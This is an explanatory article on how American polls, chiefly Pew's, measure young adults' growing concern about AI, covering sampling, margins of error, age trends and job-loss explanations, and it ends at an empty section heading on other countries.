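# Young people's opinion of AI and how polls about feared technologies have been read

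## What can a poll about a feared technology tell us?

In June 2026, 55% of American adults under 30 told the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, that the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life made them more concerned than excited. It was the first time a majority of this age group had said so. McClain and Park (2026) published the result that August in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Pollsters have asked similar questions in the past about computers, nuclear power and genetically modified food. They have also asked about dangers that investigators looked for and could not find, such as secret satanic cults. Whether any of those older polls helps us interpret the new one depends on exactly what the pollsters asked and how well a few thousand respondents can represent a whole country.

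### Four kinds of question

Headlines about "fear of AI" tend to conflate how people feel about AI, what they expect to happen, what they believe is true now, and what policies they prefer, which pollsters measure separately.

The 55% figure measures how respondents feel. According to the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), they chose between "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" and equally both, and Pew varied the order of the first two so that neither benefited from always being listed first. A balance question like this shows which of two feelings is stronger, but not how strong either one is. Someone who is slightly uneasy and not at all excited gives the same answer as someone who lies awake worrying about AI.

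In the same survey, Pew asked whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs, or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. Of all adults, 71% expected fewer. Nobody can know whether they are right until 2046. People who expect fewer jobs are also not necessarily concerned about AI. Americans aged 65 and over were the most concerned age group in June 2026 but the least likely to expect fewer jobs, which suggests that the two questions measure different things.

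*The New Satanic Panic* (Klofstad, Christley and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 survey that asked 2,001 American adults how far they agreed that "members of satanic cults secretly abuse thousands of children every year". A third agreed or strongly agreed. Unlike the jobs forecast, this is a claim about present fact, so it was already true or false on the day of the interview. Police, courts and journalists can investigate it, and the number of people who believe it does not affect what they will find.

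A policy question would ask, for instance, whether the government should make companies slow down the development of AI. In a separate survey in February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked a similar question, whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 63% answered "too quickly". But the question didn't cover who should do what about it. In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. The two shares add up to 130%, so at least 30% of adults must hold both views, and it's not obvious that these people would want the government to make companies slow down.

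Researchers who study attitudes also distinguish between what people think, feel and do. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined a database of 189 public surveys on AI and found that 88% of the questions concerned thinking (knowledge, beliefs, evaluations), 7% behaviour and only 4% emotion. The review also warns against inferring one from another. For example, two thirds of under-30s told Pew Research Center (2026) in February that they use chatbots, the highest share of any age group, but their use alone doesn't show what they think or feel about AI.

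Respondents to any question about "AI" also have to decide what the word refers to. When Pew asked people in February for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. A person who worries about AI may be thinking of one or more of these.

### How a sample stands for a population

Polling theory requires every member of a population to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. The results from random samples will then scatter around the true figure in a way that mathematics can describe. A probability panel is a standing group of respondents whom a pollster recruits by random selection to meet this condition.

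Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how Pew chose people for the June survey. About once a year, Pew draws a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's file of addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It sends each household a letter with a small payment and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part, so that the household doesn't just choose its most willing member. People who agree join the panel, and Pew draws a fresh sample from the panel for each survey. In June it invited 4,069 panellists, and 3,488 answered, 126 by telephone and the rest online.

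That is a response rate of 86%, but it covers only the last of four steps. About 12% of the people Pew first approached answered the recruitment survey. Of the respondents it then invited onto the panel, 74% agreed to join, and 40% of those who joined were still active by June. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

Pew's statisticians deal with the missing 97% by weighting. They count some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one, until the sample matches the population on traits that include age, education, race, religion, party, frequency of internet use and vote in the 2024 presidential election. This corrects any imbalance in those traits. But if people who throw away letters from pollsters feel differently about AI than other people of the same age, schooling and internet habits, weighting can't remove the resulting error, and the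 survey data alone would not reveal it.

Respondents in an opt-in sample volunteer for online surveys rather than being drawn from a list, and the survey company then weights the sample to resemble the population. OPRE (2024), a research office in the US health department, describes these weights as estimates of an "unknown (and unknowable)" probability of taking part. The method works if volunteers hold the same opinions as non-volunteers who match them on the weighted traits, which is a strong assumption. Langer (2026), an American pollster, cites a series of studies in which opt-in samples gave less accurate estimates of population characteristics than probability samples did.

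A probability panel with a cumulative response rate of 3% relies on much the same kind of assumption as a non-probability sample, so the two differ less sharply than textbooks suggest. The panel does at least start with a random draw in which the chances of selection are known. Probability samples are also less common. Of the 112 AI studies whose sampling method Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used them, while 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustment.

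### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample will miss the true figure by some amount, because chance decides who is in it. The margin of error is the range within which pollsters expect this kind of miss to stay, usually 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where p is the share who gave an answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, in which 95% of cases lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. The product p × (1 − p) is largest when p is one half, and pollsters normally quote the margin for that case, as AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) explains (AAPOR is the American pollsters' professional association). With p at one half the formula shrinks to 0.98 divided by the square root of n. A sample of 1,000 then has a margin of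 3.1 percentage points.

The square root is what makes trouble for anyone interested in the young. To halve the margin a pollster needs four times as many people, and a subgroup has only its own members to count. If a survey of 1,000 adults includes 200 from some group, the margin for that group is 6.9 points, whatever the margin for the whole. The June survey contained 569 adults under 30, and the formula gives them 0.98 / √569, or 4.1 points. The published margins from Pew Research Center (2026) are somewhat wider than the formula alone would make them:

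| Group, June 2026 | Respondents | Margin by the formula | Margin Pew reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 3,488 | ±1.7 | ±1.8 |
| 18–29 | 569 | ±4.1 | ±4.7 |
| 30–49 | 1,256 | ±2.8 | ±3.1 |
| 50–64 | 902 | ±3.3 | ±3.5 |
| 65 and over | 756 | ±3.6 | ±3.9 |

Weighting accounts for the difference. When some respondents count for more than others, the sample is only as precise as a smaller unweighted one. Pew published the adjusted size for one small group in its February survey, the 127 people who had heard nothing at all about AI. They were equivalent to 97 respondents, and putting 97 in the formula gives the ±10 points that Pew reported. By the same reasoning, the 569 young adults in the June survey were equivalent to about 435.

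With a margin of error of 4.7 points, the 55% cited at the start stands for a range from about 50.3% to 59.7%, so even the low end is a majority, though barely. Comparisons between two surveys are less certain because both figures can be off. If each has a margin of 4.7 points and the samples are independent, the margin on the difference is √(4.7² + 4.7²), or about 6.6 points. A five-point rise among the under-30s from one year to the next could well be chance, but a twelve-point rise would be hard to explain that way.

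This arithmetic doesn't apply to opt-in samples. Volunteers have no known chance of selection, so, as Gallup notes, a pollster can't calculate the ordinary margin. Many firms print a plus-or-minus figure anyway. Pew Research Center's *Variability of survey estimates* (2018) explains that such a figure must rest on a model of what other, hypothetical samples would have looked like. AAPOR prefers to call this figure a "credibility interval" and urges caution, because the assumptions behind it are hard to check. For either type of sample, the margin covers only chance variation in sampling, not other errors such as those caused by badly worded questions.

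### Who counts as young

Pew's "young adults" are aged 18 to 29. The polling firm Gallup, whose surveys supply much of the evidence on this age group, reports on Gen Z, which Walsh (2026), a journalist at *Education Week*, defines as people born between 1997 and 2012. They were 14 to 29 in 2026. Gallup's group therefore includes schoolchildren who can't vote and mostly haven't started a career, so its percentages can't be treated as a continuation of Pew's even when the questions look alike. Other pollsters include older people among the young. In a British poll on AI in July 2025, Ipsos (2025) reported results for both 16 to 34-year-olds (714 people) and Gen Z (496 people). About three in ten of the wider group belonged to the previous generation.

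A fixed age band also contains different people over time. Americans who were 18 to 29 in June 2026 were born between roughly 1996 and 2008. In November 2021, when Pew first asked the balance question, the same band included people born from about 1991 to 2003, and anyone who was 18 to 21 in 2026 was too young to take part. A change in the result for "ages 18–29" may therefore come partly from people changing their minds and partly from younger people replacing older ones.

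### Moral panic and the two favourite comparisons

A moral panic is a sudden, widely shared alarm about a supposed threat, with a response out of proportion to the evidence. The standard American example is the Satanic Panic of the 1980s, when rumours of organised ritual abuse of children spread across the country and courts sent people to prison for crimes that had not happened.

People who want to discount a poll cite belief in satanic cults, or a survey of the early 1990s whose sponsors inferred that millions of Americans might have been abducted by aliens. Both cases use large percentages from real surveys to show that a claim need not have any truth in it just because many people make it. If someone offers the 55% of young adults who are more worried than excited about AI as proof that AI is dangerous, a sceptic can fairly reply that 33% of Americans believe in the cults.

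The comparison with polls about cults is a weaker objection to the AI poll itself. The item about cults concerns a present fact, and once investigators have searched and found nothing, those who agreed with it were mistaken. But the AI poll measures a feeling towards a technology that exists and that most of the worried young people use. To show that the feeling is misplaced, a sceptic would have to dispute its grounds, for example by arguing that the expected job losses won't come or will matter less than people suppose. Polls about cults provide no evidence on such questions.

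The comparison is also limited because, as Klofstad and colleagues point out, pollsters asked very little about satanic abuse before, during or just after the panic of the 1980s. Their own 33% figure dates from 2022, so nobody can compare how belief in the cults rose at the time with the trend for AI.

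## How worried are young Americans, and how fast has worry risen?

Pew has asked American adults six times since November 2021 whether they feel more concerned or more excited about AI. Over that period, the share of under-30s who feel more concerned than excited rose from 31% to 55%, and the share who feel more excited fell from 25% to 11%. Concern grew more in this age group than in any other. But it started from a low level, and nearly all of the growth came in two bursts, only one of which was unique to under-30s.

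### The six surveys

The question asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes respondents feel overall. They can answer that they are more excited than concerned, that they are more concerned than excited, or that they feel both equally. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the wording and the dates of all six surveys, and McClain and Park break the answers down by age:

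| % of each group | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned, 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| More concerned, 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| More concerned, 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| More concerned, 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| More concerned, all adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
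| More excited, 18–29 | 25 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 14 | 11 |
| More excited, 30–49 | 21 | 18 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| More excited, 50–64 | 13 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| More excited, 65 and over | 11 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| More excited, all adults | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Nearly everyone else chose "equally concerned and excited". About half of under-30s were in this middle group in December 2022. The share was 39% in June 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), and about a third a year later. Since December 2022, concern among under-30s has risen 26 points and excitement has fallen 8, so most of the growth in concern corresponds to the shrinking of the middle group. These are net changes between samples, so they don't show how individuals' answers changed.

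Pew's first survey, in 2021, is not quite comparable with the others. It asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that such programs learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. That explanation may have made respondents think of something like a phone that takes dictation. Pew dropped it in 2022, so the five later surveys are more comparable with one another. Without 2021, the rise in concern among young people is slightly larger (29% to 55%), but the fall in excitement shrinks from 14 points to 8, because the other 6 points were lost between the first survey and the second, when the wording changed.

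Pew's panel surveys were entirely online until June 2024, and Pew provided tablets to adults without internet at home. It now interviews a few panellists by telephone, but they made up under 4% of the June 2026 sample, which is probably too few to affect the trend.

### Two separate rises

The largest increase came in the shortest gap between surveys, the less than eight months from December 2022 to the first week of August 2023. The share of all adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%. It rose in all four age groups, by 13 points among under-30s, 14 among people aged 30 to 49, and 16 in both older groups.

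The second rise in concern began after August 2024 and was almost entirely among the young, whose concern went from 39% to 55% in 22 months. Over the same period, concern rose 4 points among those aged 30–49, fell 9 points among those aged 50–64, and ended where it started among those aged 65 and over.

McClain and Park correctly write that for Americans aged 30 and older, the increase came mainly in the first two years. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern then fell rather than levelling off. It peaked at 59% in 2023 and has been lower in each survey since. At 47%, it is now only 6 points above its 2021 level and is the lowest of the four age groups.

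Concern has risen most among the young, but it is highest among adults aged 65 and over, at 59%, 4 points above the young. The margin of error on that gap, calculated from the two groups' published margins, is √(4.7² + 3.9²), or 6.1 points, so the two groups may well be equally concerned, and McClain and Park treat them as level. In 2023 the gap was 19 points. The young have shifted even more relative to the 50–64 group, which they trailed by 17 points in 2023 and now lead by 8, with a margin of error of 5.9 points on that lead.

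The rise among under-30s doesn't show in the figure for all adults, which has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. Under-30s are roughly a fifth of American adults, so their 8-point rise in the latest year adds about 1.6 points to the national figure. That figure rose by 2 points, and the changes in the three older groups nearly cancelled out. On the balance question, under-30s are warier than ever, but Americans overall are exactly as wary as they were in August 2023. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) nevertheless reported from the same Pew data that Americans are "warier about the technology than ever".

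In the June 2025 survey too, some gaps were wider than the one between age groups. The widest was between frequent and infrequent users of AI. Among people who said they interact with AI several times a day or more, 42% were more concerned than excited, compared with 62% of those who interact with it least often. Men and women were 10 points apart (45% and 55%), and the youngest and oldest adults were 9 points apart. Supporters of the two main parties were almost identical (50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, counting people who lean towards each). Young adults use chatbots more than any other age group, yet they were only 1 point less concerned than people in their thirties and forties.

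The series for the young also dips twice, from 31% to 29% in 2022 and from 42% to 39% in 2024, but both dips could be chance. To distinguish a 3-point fall from chance, each survey would have needed the equivalent of a simple random sample of more than 2,100 under-30s. The 2023 survey, the largest for which the Pew Research Center reports used here give a size, had 11,201 respondents and a margin of error of 1.4 points. After weighting, that margin corresponds to a simple random sample of about 4,900 adults, perhaps a thousand of them under 30.

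### Is eight points in a year more than chance?

The latest rise, from 47% to 55%, was the one that made news. Testing whether it is statistically significant requires the number of under-30s in each survey and some allowance for weighting. Pew Research Center reports 761 respondents under 30 in June 2025, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The June 2026 survey had 569, with a margin of 4.7 points.

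The first step is to work out how many respondents each sample was worth. Turning the formula for the margin around gives

effective sample = (0.98 / margin)²

which comes to about 544 for 2025, against the 435 already given for 2026. Dividing the actual number of respondents by the effective number gives what statisticians call the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design inflate the variance of the estimate. It is 1.40 for the young in 2025 and 1.31 in 2026. In other words, Pew interviewed 40% more young people in 2025 than a simple random sample would have needed for the same precision.

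The second step is the standard error of each percentage, which is the typical size of a chance miss:

2025: √(0.47 × 0.53 / 544) = 0.0214, or 2.1 points

2026: √(0.55 × 0.45 / 435) = 0.0239, or 2.4 points

Like the margins earlier, the two errors combine as squares:

difference: √(0.0214² + 0.0239²) = 0.032, or 3.2 points

The observed rise of 8 points is 2.5 times this standard error. If young people's opinion had not changed, two samples like these would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about once in 80 tries. The 95% margin of error on the change is 6.3 points (1.96 × 3.2), so the data are consistent with a true rise of about 2 to 14 points.

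By the usual standard, the rise is larger than chance would explain, though how much larger is quite uncertain. Using the raw numbers of respondents, without accounting for weighting, would give a margin of error of 5.4 points, which overstates the precision of the data. Rounding doesn't change the result. Pew publishes whole percentages, so the change in the sample could have been as small as 7 points, but the combined margin would be at most 6.4 points, even allowing for rounding in the published margins.

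The same arithmetic for the other age groups puts the result in context:

| Age | June 2025 | June 2026 | Change | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 47 | 55 | +8 | ±6.3 |
| 30–49 | 48 | 51 | +3 | ±4.0 |
| 50–64 | 52 | 47 | −5 | ±4.7 |
| 65 and over | 56 | 59 | +3 | ±5.0 |

The fall among people aged 50 to 64 also just exceeds its margin of error, although the unrounded fall could be within it. The fall got much less attention than the rise among the young.

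Looking at four groups and then writing about the one that moved most raises the risk of mistaking chance variation for a real change. If nothing had changed in any of the groups, the probability that at least one would move by 2.5 standard errors is about 5%, compared with roughly 1% for a single group picked in advance. Taken alone, the one-year rise is only decent evidence of a real change.

Concern among the young had also risen by 8 points the year before, however, and two such rises in a row are much harder to attribute to chance. Another pollster found something similar with a different question. In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of adults who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and Gallup says that perceptions worsened particularly among young adults. There too, the national figure only returned to about its 2023 level of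 40%.

The calculation also assumes that the two samples are unrelated, which isn't strictly true. Pew drew both from the same panel, so some people may have answered in both years. This probably makes the test a little too cautious, because an unusually anxious person who answers twice raises both figures, and the effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Bias from missing the 97% of people whom Pew's recruitment and surveys never reach can cancel in a similar way. If the young people among them are consistently calmer about AI than those who take part, both percentages are too high by about the same amount, but the change between them is still right. The change is therefore more reliable than either percentage, as long as the kind of person who joins the panel stays the same.

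Excitement about AI fell from 14% to 11% in one year, which gave Axios its headline. That 3-point drop is within the 4.1-point margin of error for the change, so it could be due to chance. The decline is clear only over a longer period, such as the fall from 19% in 2024.

### The rise since 2021

We can test the rise from 31% to 55% without knowing exactly how many young people Pew interviewed in 2021. If the 2021 margin of error was about as wide as the 2026 one, the margin on the change is 6.6 points, so the true rise is between roughly 17 and 31 points.

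The whole 24-point rise would fall within the margin of error on the change only if the 2021 sample were very small. The 2026 survey contributes 4.7 points to that margin, so the 2021 survey would have to contribute √(24² − 4.7²), or about 23.5 points. The formula gives a margin that wide for a sample of 17 people, and a national survey that reports results by age has far more young respondents than that.

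Sampling error is therefore no longer a serious objection over the full period. The remaining doubts are that the wording changed, which starting the comparison in 2022 avoids, and that the age group is now made up of partly different people.

Worry has risen by an average of about 5 points a year since November 2021, but the rise has been uneven. It rose 13 points in eight months, stopped rising for a year, and then rose 16 points in less than two years. People tend to project the most recent pace of 8 points a year into the future, but that figure has a margin of error of more than 6 points.

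### What the young have become gloomier about

The balance question is too general to show whether young people have soured on AI as a whole or on some uses of it. Other Pew questions help distinguish the two, and the clearest trend is in answers about medicine.

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports whether Americans expect patients' health to get better or worse if AI is used in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. In 2022, 29% of under-30s expected worse outcomes, and a larger share expected better ones. By June 2026, 45% expected worse outcomes and only 31% expected better ones. The 16-point rise in the share expecting worse outcomes is more than twice the margin of error for comparing two samples of this size.

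Older people went the other way. Among those aged 65 and over, 42% now expect AI to improve patients' health, 8 points more than in 2022, and 26% expect it to do harm. With the young and the old moving in opposite directions, the national result barely changed, at 37% who expect better outcomes and 36% who expect worse. The young are the more pessimistic group on this question, though not on the balance question. The share expecting worse outcomes also rose by 11 points among Hispanic adults and 12 among Black adults, groups that overlap with the young.

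The health result makes the general trend more believable, because it shows young people shifting on a concrete question about what AI will do, where they could easily have stayed hopeful. It is weaker as independent confirmation, because the 2026 figures for both questions come from the same survey of 569 young adults. If the young panellists Pew drew that June were unusually gloomy, both figures would be too high.

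The June figures are imprecise because the subgroups are small, a problem that a survey from October 2026 partly addresses. Pew Research Center interviewed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October, with a margin of error of 1.5 points for the whole sample. This time, Pew says, it deliberately included more 18 to 29-year-olds than their share of the population, then weighted them back down to that share. This makes the estimate for young adults more precise without giving them extra influence on the national result.

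*Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Gottfried, Anderson and Park, 2026) reports a sharp rise in the share of Americans who expect AI to have a negative effect over the next 20 years on the environment and on schooling from kindergarten through high school. Young adults are driving both increases. More Americans also worry that AI is moving too fast.

Under-30s are only about a fifth of adults, which limits how much they can drive the national figure. A 10-point increase among them would raise it by 2 points if nobody else moved. A sharp national rise therefore means either that the young shifted a lot or that older people shifted in the same direction, but less. The second seems more likely. If so, the young are ahead of a wider change on these two subjects, whereas on health care they are moving in the opposite direction from the oldest adults.

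The October questions ask for forecasts about particular parts of life, so their results can't be added to the concerned-or-excited series as a seventh point. They do fit with Pew Research Center's February results, reported in *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society* (2026), in which under-30s were already the age group most likely to expect harm from AI, both to society and to themselves. Which age group is most worried depends on the question. People aged 65 and over have the highest figure when Pew asks about the balance of concern and excitement, while under-30s have the highest when it asks whether AI will do damage over the next two decades. Part of the reason may be that 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds have different stakes in the next 20 years, though these surveys don't test that.

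Even with a majority more concerned than excited about AI, young Americans may still be willing to use it and feel some control over it. In June 2025, when 47% of them were more concerned than excited, 77% said they would let AI assist them at least a little with day-to-day activities. Only 42% felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, compared with 74% of those aged 65 and over. The young were the age group most likely to feel in control, but their concern still rose by 8 points over the following year. Pew would have to ask about control again to show whether that confidence also fell.

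All these figures exclude Americans under 18, because Pew's panel covers only adults. Pew surveys teenagers separately, and McClain and Park note that worry about job loss also came up in its research on teenagers, published in February 2026. That makes it harder to attribute the worry entirely to looking for a first job after college, which most teenagers have not yet done.

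## Why are young Americans worried, and do young people elsewhere feel the same?

The best-supported explanation is that young Americans expect AI to take jobs. This expectation has risen fastest in the age group whose concern about AI has risen fastest, and payroll records show a shortfall of workers in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI. But young Europeans also fear for jobs and are much less worried about AI in general, so this fear can't be the whole explanation.

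### Expecting fewer jobs

In June 2026, 73% of Americans under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. The rise of 12 points is well outside the margin of error of about 6.6 points for comparing two samples of this size. The figures that McClain and Park give for each age group can be set beside the change in general concern over the same two years:

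| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | Change | Change in "more concerned than excited" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61 | 73 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66 | 74 | +8 | +4 |
| 50–64 | 69 | 72 | +3 | −9 |
| 65 and over | 58 | 63 | +5 | 0 |

The more an age group's expectation of job losses rose, the more its concern about AI rose (or the less it fell). We would expect this pattern if worry about jobs were driving worry about AI, but it is only weak evidence. Four groups would rank in the same order on both measures by chance one time in 24, and people who turn against AI for some other reason may then become more willing to believe that it destroys jobs.

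Among those aged 50 to 64, 72% expect fewer jobs, about the same share as among the young, yet their general concern fell. Most of them will have retired before the 20 years are up. Job worries aren't new either. McClain and Park note that job loss was already one of the main reasons Americans gave for their concern in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Few young Americans say they have lost a job to AI. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports a survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, conducted by the polling firm Generation Lab for Axios between 29 July and 4 August 2026. In it, 3% of respondents, or about 32 people, said they had lost a job because their employer replaced them with AI, while 24% knew someone who had and 61% knew nobody. The published margin of error, 3.01 points, is almost exactly what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 1,075 respondents, so it seems not to account for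 weighting.

Axios added the first two figures together and reported that 27% believe they or someone they know has lost a job to AI. That sounds like a lot of lost jobs, but it takes surprisingly few to produce such a figure. Suppose a share r of people have lost a job to AI, and each respondent would hear about it if it happened to any of n acquaintances. The chance of knowing at least one such person is

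1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 3%, nine acquaintances are enough to bring this to 24%. Most people would probably hear about job losses among many more than nine people. With 300 acquaintances, one loss per 1,100 people would be enough to reach 24%. The formula assumes that losses are scattered at random, but real losses cluster in certain firms and trades, so the true rate would have to be somewhat higher.

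The poll's two figures are hard to reconcile. By the same formula, if 3% of people really had lost a job to AI, almost everyone with 300 acquaintances would know one of them. Either respondents thought only of close friends, or some of the 3% were wrong about why they lost their jobs, which employers don't always explain.

Another result from the poll may matter more. 35% said it would be "very difficult" to find a job today, and another 43% said "somewhat difficult". A company that stops hiring beginners harms young people even if nobody loses a job, so a question about lost jobs would miss the problem.

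### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They compared occupations with high and low exposure to AI, which means roughly how much of the work AI could do or assist with. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less-exposed ones. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers, and no widespread job displacement across the economy.

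The 19% is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these jobs have vanished. If employment in the less-exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by 11% (1.10 × 0.81 ≈ 0.89). If the less-exposed occupations had grown by more than about 23%, employment in the exposed ones would not have fallen. The gap also doesn't show what happened to the missing workers, who may have found jobs in other occupations, stayed in education or become unemployed.

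In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) put the relative decline at 16%. It appeared mainly in employment and much less in pay, and it was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helps people do it. One would expect AI to have an effect there, which makes a coincidence less likely.

The main difficulty is that other things happened to young workers at the same time. Axios mentions remote work and employers' growing reluctance to train inexperienced staff as rival explanations for weak hiring of young office workers. The 2025 paper provides some evidence against the first, because the decline remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out occupations that people can do remotely. It also remained when they left out technology firms, which might have been cutting back after hiring too many people. They also controlled for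 shocks to individual firms, so a company that cuts staff of every kind wouldn't create the gap.

Employers' reluctance to train beginners is harder to rule out. If the occupations exposed to AI are also the ones where beginners need the most training, a drop in employers' willingness to train would produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect. The lack of a gap among experienced workers is consistent with either explanation.

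Other research finds that AI has had little effect on jobs. The European Central Bank (ECB) surveyed firms and concluded that AI was not yet replacing jobs in Europe, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). Two thirds of the firms said their employees used AI tools, but only about a quarter invested in AI. In the United States, The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) mentions a study arguing that weak hiring in general is hurting young workers more than AI is. It also mentions Harvard research on start-ups built around AI, which hire fewer junior workers and more senior ones.

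These findings conflict less than they seem to. The survey of firms covers whole workforces, whereas the payroll study covers a narrow age group in certain occupations. A firm could replace two beginners with one experienced person and truthfully report that AI hasn't reduced its need for staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves see no displacement in the economy as a whole. The disagreement is over how much of the employment shortfall among young people comes from AI and how much from a weak job market.

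The European Training Foundation (2026), an EU agency, warns that theoretical measures of exposure often overstate job losses because they focus on whether automation is technically feasible. That criticism applies to forecasts that treat every exposed job as lost, but less to the payroll study, which uses exposure only to sort occupations and then counts the people employed in them.

These effects are small enough that most worried young people are probably not reporting something that has happened to them. Axios puts unemployment among college graduates under 29 at 3.1% before the pandemic and 3.7% since 2022, a difference of 6 people in every 1,000. The payroll gap is much larger, but it covers only workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, and Pew's youngest group also includes students, electricians and nurses. Most of the 73% must be basing their forecast on what they hear and read,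 or on what they expect AI to become. The forecast may still be right, since the payroll gap has widened steadily since August 2025, roughly as it would if a larger change were beginning.

### Creativity and human connection

Young adults are also more likely than older adults to think that chatbots hurt their own creativity. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Of those under 30, 25% said that using chatbots helps their creativity and 20% said it hurts. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 10% and 2%, but most people that age don't use chatbots. Among chatbot users, about 30% of those under 30 think chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with 23% of those aged 30 to 49, 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 9% of those 65 and over.

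This judgement concerns something young people do themselves, often daily, so it deserves more weight than an impression of a technology they have only read about. But it is a minority view among young users, and slightly more of them say chatbots help.

Young Americans' worry about human connection seems to be mostly about other people's relationships. McClain and Park write that under-30s largely think AI will make creativity and connection harder to come by. Older people share much of this pessimism. Tangermann reports in *Désabusé et Méfiant*, an article for the news site Futurism, that a majority of American adults told Pew AI will worsen people's ability to think creatively, and half said the same about forming meaningful relationships. But when Pew asked in February how chatbots affected respondents' own relationships, the answers differed little by age. One in five under-30s goes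 to chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over, so young people have had more chance to notice any damage.

We can't tell whether fears about creativity grew alongside general concern without earlier answers to the same questions. Some evidence from Europe also suggests that people can hold such fears and remain hopeful about AI. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that studies children and technology, found that 62% of teenagers in its EU survey thought AI would reduce creativity, and 54% worried about becoming too dependent on it. Yet 59% of the teenagers said AI would help society in the long term, compared with 40% of parents.

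### Are young people gloomy about everything?

Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, suggested to Axios that worry about AI is part of a wider mood. Young people are "kind of thumbs-down on everything", he said, and AI is easy to blame. Many of the 18- to 34-year-olds in his own poll were gloomy about the economy and politics. 48% rated the national economy as "poor" and 66% disapproved of President Trump's performance. When asked which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, 36% chose neither, a larger share than chose either party. And 28% thought it very unlikely that they would own a home within ten years.

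But people can be unhappy about several things for separate reasons. A good test would be whether respondents who call the economy poor are more worried about AI than those who don't. Talev gives only the totals for each question, but some of the groups must overlap. Since 78% said it would be difficult to find a job and 71% said they were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier, at least 49% must have said both. Likewise, at least 37% both disapprove of Trump and are at least as comfortable with AI as they were a year earlier.

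So at least about half of these young Americans think poorly of the job market but have not become less comfortable with AI. This is evidence against the idea that gloom about the economy automatically spreads to AI, but it doesn't refute it, because someone who was very uneasy in 2025 and is just as uneasy now counts as "as comfortable". The result is also compatible with the 8-point rise in concern that Pew measured, since up to 29% may have become less comfortable.

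Pew's February survey offers another test of whether young people are mainly pessimistic about their own lives, because it asked the same people how AI would affect society and them personally over the next 20 years. Among under-30s, 48% expected a negative effect on society and 37% a negative effect on themselves, compared with 35% and 28% of those aged 65 and over. The gap between the age groups was 13 points on the question about society and 9 points on the personal one. If young people were mainly pessimistic about their own lives, the personal question should show the larger gap.

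Even these gaps are partly due to older people being less sure. On the personal question, 29% of the oldest group answered "not sure", compared with 12% of the youngest. Excluding those answers, 42% of under-30s and 39% of people aged 65 and over expect AI to affect them badly. For society, the shares are 52% and 44%. The small gap on the personal question also fits poorly with the simplest version of the job explanation, because young people who feared mainly for their own careers should stand out more there.

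Comparisons between countries give some support to general pessimism as an explanation. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, the polling firm's summary of a survey in 30 countries, says that excitement about AI seems tied to people's economic outlook. But a pattern across countries may not hold for individuals within one country. To explain the American trend, general pessimism would also have to have grown since 2024 among people under 30 but not among those aged 50 to 64, whose concern about AI fell.

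### The same technology in other countries

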